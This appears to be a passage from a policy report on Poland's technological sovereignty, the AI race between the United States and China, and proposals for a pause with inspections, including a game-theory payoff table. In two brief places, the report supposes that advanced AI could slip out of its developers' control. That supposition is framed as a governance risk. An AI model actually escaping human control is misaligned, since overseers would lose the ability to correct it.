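Gawkowski's definition suits disputes with platforms. If Facebook ignores a Polish court, Poland can enforce its law against the company. Poland could not have used its law to reverse Washington's June decision, because Anthropic would have followed the American order even if Poland had fined it for breaking a contract. This is why the investments in technology on Gawkowski's list are also necessary.

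Konopczyński (2026) argues for those investments in *Suwerenne AI po polsku*. He directs research at NASK, which helps to build one of the models he recommends, so he is not a neutral judge. He wrote before the June decision, but he could already point to American "digital" sanctions against members of the International Criminal Court and to threats to cut off Ukraine's Starlink. He sees real digital sovereignty as the ability to switch between foreign and domestic suppliers affordably and without interruption.

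Poland has two families of language models that could serve as domestic alternatives. A consortium of the digital ministry, universities, NASK and other state institutes develops PLLuM, which is trained on Polish data for use in public administration, including the mObywatel app that Poles use for official business. Bielik is a grassroots project whose makers train it on several languages and hope to enter other European markets. Poznań is getting a computing centre called PIAST AI, with a thousand graphics processors, which was due to start work in 2026. A consortium led by the AGH university is building a second centre in Kraków. Konopczyński says a much larger "gigafactory" for the Baltic region would be a breakthrough. The gigafactory was still only a possibility in September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Anna Streżyńska* (2026).

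Zybertowicz acknowledges that Europe depends on others most deeply for chips, that Poland has neither cheap energy nor rare earths to bargain with, and that a sudden break with American suppliers would be catastrophic. Responsibility for AI is scattered over many ministries and agencies, which he considers the weakest point and also the cheapest to fix. If Polish firms stay small, he expects French and German ones to take the market. Poland would then still depend on foreign suppliers, though ones under EU law.

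In June, Tusk announced a government "sovereignty test" on the advice of his Council of the Future. It would apply to state technology purchases above 5 million złoty and infrastructure projects above 15 million, and would assess how much control each one leaves the state over its systems and data. The government was still working on the test on 26 June, according to PCH24.pl's *„Rz”: rząd Tuska próbuje bronić się przed oprogramowaniem Big Techów* (2026). Jarosław Sokolnicki, whose company installs AI systems, suggested that for AI the test should check whether the buyer owns the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training and cannot run without), can move the system without the supplier's consent, and controls the architecture.

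These are good questions, and a helpline on Fable 5 would have failed at least the first, but the test might not have applied to it. Companies usually charge for models by use, so a ministry could easily run a helpline on a foreign model for less than 5 million złoty. A threshold based on price may therefore miss dangerous purchases because they are cheap.

The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, shortly before the Anthropic decision. Rzeczpospolita describes the package's two main proposed laws. A cloud and AI act would set four levels of digital sovereignty and make public bodies examine how much their systems depend on foreign companies. In practice, it would stop officials from entrusting sensitive health, financial and court data to large American cloud companies, three of which hold more than 70 per cent of the EU market. A second chips act would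 try to create demand for European chips and let the Commission force manufacturers to fill critical orders first during a shortage. Europe makes less than a tenth of the world's semiconductors and relies entirely on Asia for the most advanced ones. Michał Matlak, who heads a Polish innovation institute, told Rzeczpospolita that the package was fairly moderate and not a confrontation with the United States.

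### Owning the technology or depending on it less

Zybertowicz and the Polish government disagree about how a state can regain control. Zybertowicz wants society to depend less on digital technology, through his moratorium and offline areas of life. The government mainly wants to rely on technology that Poles or other Europeans control.

With ownership, the ministry would run its helpline on PLLuM or Bielik, on servers in Poznań. The American order would not have affected it, because the weights would be stored in Poland and nobody abroad could withdraw them. The chips would still be imported, so an export ban could stop the ministry from buying more, though the ones it already had would keep running. The helpline would probably also give worse answers than one built on Fable 5, but drafting replies to routine letters may not need the best model.

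Polish ownership does less to address Zybertowicz's main concern, because a Polish platform that earned its money from attention would have the same reason as TikTok to promote outrage. In *Autonomia zamiast suwerenności*, a paper for the Polish Economic Institute, Leśniewicz (2026) argues that people who discuss technological sovereignty often don't say whose sovereignty they mean, which lets companies and sector lobbies pass off their interests as the nation's. He says it should belong to the citizens. By that standard, moving a contract from Microsoft to a Polish cloud company benefits Poles only if it gives them more say or better service.

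To depend less on the model, the ministry would keep enough trained officials to answer letters without it, and use it only to save them time. In June 2026, replies would then only have slowed down. Keeping these officials would also protect against failures unrelated to Washington, such as a cyberattack on the Poznań servers. But the ministry would have to pay every year for staff it seldom needed, and finance ministers tend to cut such costs first. The officials would also need regular practice, or they would forget how to do the work.

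Leśniewicz proposes a middle course he calls technological autonomy, in which a country identifies its critical dependencies, builds its own capacity where realistic, and manages the rest. He warns that duplicating everything at home is expensive. I think this is the best advice available for the helpline, and it is close to Konopczyński's idea of switching. If a ministry had tested PLLuM as a standby and kept its instructions and records in a portable form, it could have used Fable 5 until the day of the order and lost little afterwards.

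The standby works for letters because they don't need the best model. Cyber defence is harder, since the defender has to find a flaw before an attacker does, and the attacker may have the best model there is. Rzeczpospolita reports that shortly before NASK's agreement with OpenAI became known, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned of mass attacks with advanced AI within months. Poland cannot build a model of that class soon, and using less AI in its own offices would not take it away from attackers. In *Między wolnością a bezpieczeństwem*, Dukaj (2025) asks whether smaller states must give up technological sovereignty to be safe from cyberattack, because only the largest blocs have the capital and scale to manage both. For now Poland protects its systems with a model provided by an American company, and the June order showed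 how quickly Washington can withdraw that kind of access.

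## Whether and how governments should slow the AI race

Backup models and trained officials would help Poland cope with an AI race driven by other countries, but Zybertowicz wants the race itself to slow down, along with the digital revolution behind it. His proposals range from creating a world agency to teaching children to put down their phones. Most omit information a government would need before acting.

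### What Zybertowicz would stop

In the interview with Domarecki, Zybertowicz returned to the technological moratorium from the 2015 book and said its purpose was to slow social change. He argued that innovation must stop being an idol because it often tears social bonds apart. He did not say which technologies the moratorium would halt, for how long or on whose orders, and he did not address the idea to Poland, the EU or anyone else. The open letter of March 2023 more specifically asked for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). Outsiders could at least have tried to check whether companies were observing that pause, but they cannot check compliance with Zybertowicz's moratorium until someone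 defines what it covers.

His call for slower digitisation has a clearer target, the habit of connecting everything to the network until the Internet of Things becomes an "Internet of Everything". He again names no authority to carry this out, but a national government could do part of it alone, for example by keeping paper forms and leaving some hospital equipment offline. If Poland did so, it would slow the state digitisation that he praises elsewhere.

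Of Zybertowicz's proposals, offline areas of life need the least government authority. He wants institutions and zones deliberately cut off from the network, and a fashion for living offline modelled on the slow-life movement. A Polish school or parish could set up such a zone now, without anything outside it having to stop. The zone might well protect the people inside, but it would not slow AI companies at all.

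He had made the same point in more personal terms at a cybersecurity forum in Kraków, which Harris covered in *Humans must learn digital abstinence, to protect ourselves* (2017). Zybertowicz said that regulation should start with "our minds", and that parents should practise digital abstinence and teach it to their children. He also wanted to "get rid of every sort of addictive technology", which would mean a ban and require someone to decide which apps count as addictive. Aleksandra Przegalińska, an AI expert at Kozminski University, replied that people who lost their technology would find other addictions. She preferred to teach children how technology works and how to defend themselves against things like online hate speech.

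Zybertowicz doubts that education would be enough. He told Domarecki that many people, perhaps most, lack the genetic endowment for reflective thinking or live among others who do not reward it, so it is utopian to expect mass schooling to turn almost everyone into reflective citizens. He cited no research for this claim, which also weakens the case for his own remedy, digital abstinence, because people who cannot reflect on their habits are unlikely to keep it up. By March 2025, however, he was calling for training in critical thinking, according to Wójcik-Brzezińska.

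The other proposals come from that 2025 lecture in Skierniewice. Regaining power over algorithms presumably means changing how platforms choose what people see, but it is unclear from the report of the lecture who would regain it. The EU is the most plausible candidate, since its Digital Services Act already sets rules for feeds.

Zybertowicz's slogan "Let's cut off the oxygen to techno-enthusiasts" is even vaguer. It could mean that editors and audiences should give techno-enthusiasts less attention, or that a government should censor them. He has not behaved as if he meant either, since he replied to Maciej Michalewski, head of the recruitment software company Element, who had attacked him in a blog post.

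Only the agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is plainly meant for the whole world. Zybertowicz thinks that AI will slip out of control without such an agency. Asked whether global regulation was possible, he said that it always depends on political will. That is true, but it leaves open where the will would come from.

Zybertowicz has no known public statement on the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, or on the 2023 letter. His essay describes a scenario with a United Nations treaty on AI ethics in 2035, antitrust cases that break Big Tech's monopoly, and a later ban on personalised echo chambers. He gives this scenario a 3 per cent chance and does not present these measures as demands. In the same scenario, regulation cuts Big Tech's profits and brings a recession, while automation causes mass unemployment.

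### The appeals of September 2026

In September 2026, leading figures at the AI companies asked for something similar. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI wymyka się spod kontroli. Trump nakazał kontynuować szaleńczy wyścig* (2026), OpenAI's Polish chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first warned in an essay that humanity was not ready for the changes AI would bring. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for a controlled slowdown in work on the leading models, independent monitoring and global rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, now the head of a rival AI company, supported Amodei.

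Amodei's reasons overlap with Zybertowicz's, in that both think technology is moving faster than society can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. But Amodei wants to slow the most advanced models, whereas Zybertowicz's moratorium covers technology in general.

Shares in technology companies, chip makers and energy suppliers fell sharply after the appeal. This is some evidence that the warnings were not only marketing, although a company that is ahead may gain from a pause even if its share price drops for a week.

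Michalewski reports Zybertowicz as saying that humanity needs an AI catastrophe, neither too strong nor too weak, to slow down, but objects that centuries of wars, which were catastrophes of that kind, have taught people nothing. The company heads changed their position without millions of deaths, so some people may be persuaded without shocks on that scale. The company heads' appeals did not persuade Donald Trump, who opposed the slowdown and called dominance in AI essential to the rivalry with China.

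China also rejected the American developers' calls for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry replied that humanity's future lay in developing AI and that others were whipping up fear, according to Ведомости's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). Chinese researchers and state media suspected that a voluntary slowdown was a trick that would entrench the American leaders and make it harder for latecomers to catch up, according to Benchmark.pl's *Chiny potępiają apel USA. Nie zamierzają zwalniać* (2026). Amodei had said that his plan would need China's cooperation, but Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

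### Whether China would exploit a pause

Szułdrzyński (2026), in *Wyścig zbrojeń AI. A jednak Donald Trump ma rację*, argues that Trump is right and that China will take advantage at once if the West decides to slow down. He begins with a sports contest for humanoid robots in Beijing in August, where a machine beat the human record for the 100 metres. He calls the event carefully staged propaganda meant to show China as the leader. He acknowledges that Przegalińska sees more hype than revolution in Chinese humanoids, but says the Chinese wanted the hype.

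Other facts support Szułdrzyński's case much better than the running robot, which is weak evidence of who would gain from a pause. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter could erase most of the American lead. China has said publicly that it will not slow down. Journalists, investors and courts would watch American companies for breaches, but Chinese companies would face no comparable scrutiny. If AI speeds up AI research, the side that moved ahead during the pause might keep pulling away afterwards. Poland could be harmed quite directly, because NASK is using an American model to look for vulnerabilities in Polish systems, and attackers might then have a better model.

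The objection that a pause would help China is also old, and some of the people making it have had an interest in it. The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, responded to the 2023 letter by warning that a pause would let China gain an advantage, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). AI Now has documented many similar cases. These interests don't make the objection wrong.

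Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for most of the past twenty years, rejects the claim that China would win if America slowed down. In Lindsay's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls it "complete BS". He says most Chinese labs are not trying to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person at mental work. The government wants AI good enough for use in 70 per cent of industry within four or five years, and 90 per cent within nine or ten. His best evidence is that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he estimates are about twice as good as Huawei's. He argues that a country in a hurry to reach general intelligence would have bought them, but China preferred to give its own chip makers customers.

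That evidence is good but not decisive, because a country preparing for a long race would also want its own chips. Graylin says American export controls pushed China toward making its own chips. He cites a Chinese food delivery company that used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model close to the leading ones.

He also says that China regulates AI more than the United States or even Europe does. Chinese authorities have checked more than 700 models before release. They also restrict addictive content and virtual girlfriends, and make labs liable for harm. Some of these rules are close to what Zybertowicz asked for in Kraków, though the same officials also check the models' political messages. Graylin adds that regulation has not slowed China down much. This is a good reply to American lobbyists who say that any rule means losing to China. But it does not show that China would join a pause,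 because the rules mainly govern what models may do to their users and leave companies free to build more capable ones.

Łukasz Gacek, who heads the China department of an institute at the Jagiellonian University, says in Gazeta.pl's *"Nowa arena rywalizacji mocarstw". Chiny reagują na zagrożenia związane z AI* that China wants to control the risks of AI without slowing the technological race, and to shape the international rules. On the same weekend as the appeals, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI. One of them is the threat to the political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The Chinese leadership is therefore worried about AI, but partly about different risks than Amodei is.

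*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and finds many critics who think Americans exaggerate China's strength. The critics recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out not to exist. Some of their evidence is now out of date, though. One comparison uses company values from 2020, and another cites an index that ranked China 23rd in the world for government readiness to use AI. Chinese models are now months behind American ones, so the claim that Americans exaggerate is a weaker reply to Szułdrzyński than it was.

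The United States and China might still agree to limit military uses of AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have taken part in a US–Chinese expert dialogue since 2019. They want humans to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments to set red lines for autonomous offensive systems, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI stwarza ryzyko zagłady nuklearnej. USA i Chiny muszą podjąć decyzję* (2026). They worry that leaders could have only minutes to tell a technical fault from an attack. Neither country gains from an accidental nuclear war, so this is easier to agree on than a general slowdown. Even so, each fears that limiting itself alone would help the other.

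### A race between two players

An example shows what Szułdrzyński and Amodei disagree about, using numbers invented for this report. Two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. Each pair of numbers lists a country's own result and then its rival's, and higher numbers are better.

| Choice | Racing alone pays | Racing alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
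| It races, the rival slows down | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| It slows down, the rival races | 1, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the column where a country does best by racing alone, racing gives it 4 and slowing gives it 3 if its rival slows down. If the rival races, racing gives it 2 and slowing gives it 1. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had slowed. Szułdrzyński and Trump argue as if countries face these payoffs.

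If racing is dangerous even for a country that races alone, perhaps because it may lose control of its own system, then a country whose rival slows down does better to slow down too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If the rival races, the country does better to race, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0, because slowing down would leave it behind and still exposed to the danger. The choice therefore depends on how much the country trusts its rival to slow down. If the probability that the rival slows down is p, the average payoff is 3p for slowing down and 1 + p for racing, so slowing down is better when p is above one half. Amodei's plan makes most sense under these conditions.

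Graylin disputes the 4 for racing alone. If a lead lasts only weeks and does not let anyone rule the world, racing alone may be worth less than slowing together, even if racing alone is quite safe. Michalewski disputes the 3 for slowing together, because he thinks every delay leads to the deaths of people whom faster research would have cured. That harm is real, but a slowdown could exempt medical uses, and Zybertowicz accepts AI for diagnosis and managing power grids.

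The United States and China may also disagree about whether racing benefits them. If Washington came to think racing was dangerous while Beijing still saw an advantage in it, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington, expecting this, would race too. Convincing an American president would therefore not be enough. Zybertowicz overlooks this difficulty when he appeals to political will.

Inspections could help in either case. If racing is dangerous, inspectors only need to reassure each side that the other has slowed down. If racing gives a country an advantage, they also need to make cheating worse than complying. Suppose each country gets 3 when both keep the agreement. A country that breaks it gets 4 if it escapes notice, but only 2 if inspectors catch it, because its rival immediately starts racing as well. If inspectors catch more than half of all breaches, cheating yields less than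 3 on average, so both countries do better to comply.

It is unclear whether inspectors could do that. The trade magazine All About Industries says that Xi Jinping would not let American AI inspectors into China, and that the United States would not let Chinese inspectors in either. The history of arms control gives some support to this pessimism. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. According to Michalewski, someone twice asked Zybertowicz why he was gloomy about controlling AI when humanity manages to control biological weapons, and both times he talked about chemical weapons, when he could have cited the Soviet programme.

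Inspectors would have one advantage with AI, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and a building that holds and powers them is hard to hide. But Graylin says that better algorithms now bring bigger gains than more chips. He estimates that ten times more computing power might bring only a twofold improvement, while changing one line of code could bring a five- or tenfold one. Inspectors who counted chips would miss improvements in code. His own proposals avoid this problem because they are more modest. He wants the two countries to set up hotlines, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for a state attack, and to warn each other about security holes in their banks and power grids. He would also have them pool research in a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. This would remove some of the reason to race, but someone would have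 to control the laboratory.

### What Poland could do

Poland is not one of the two players in the table, and no Polish decision to slow down would change what either of them does. Writing about an "AI cold war" neglects such third countries, according to He and Heeks. Poland can affect the payoffs mainly through the EU, which can decide what companies may sell to its roughly 450 million people.

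Where racing is the better choice, it scores one point more than slowing, whatever the rival does. If the EU shut out any company that broke an agreed pause, and losing the European market lowered a racing country's score by more than one point, slowing would become the better choice. In practice the loss might not be large enough. Governments that see AI as a matter of national power would accept a lot of lost sales, and Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download. Poland would also have to vote for such a rule against the wishes of the country whose model protects Polish networks.

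Poland's existing powers are more modest. The Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to a Polish AI bill, describes the bill's aim as a national system for supervising AI in line with the EU AI Act. The bill provided for a Commission for the Development and Security of AI, and the Sejm has since chosen Pamela Krzypkowska to lead it, according to Rzeczpospolita. In a Radio Kraków discussion of the law, one speaker wondered whether AI had already made states in their present form archaic, and what a single ministry in Warsaw could control. Such a ministry can control how companies use AI in Poland, but not how fast they train it in California or Hangzhou. Graylin also notes that some of the EU Act's key limits will not apply until December 2027.

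In June 2022, Zybertowicz suggested a more ambitious use of Poland's membership. In an interview that Dziennik.pl lists, he said that Poland spends billions on rockets and tanks and should also spend billions on starting an EU debate about correcting the basic forms of democracy. He wasn't talking specifically about AI, but the money could pay for work on his international agency, such as finding out what its inspectors would measure. Poland could also provide some of the inspectors, since Beijing might accept Europeans more readily than Americans. The IAEA is based in Austria, which has no nuclear weapons, and recruits from many countries. But its inspectors can work only where governments let them in, and 24 Канал's *Китай критикує заяви про необхідність жорсткого регулювання ШІ* (2026) reports that experts think a deal between Washington and Beijing is almost impossible.
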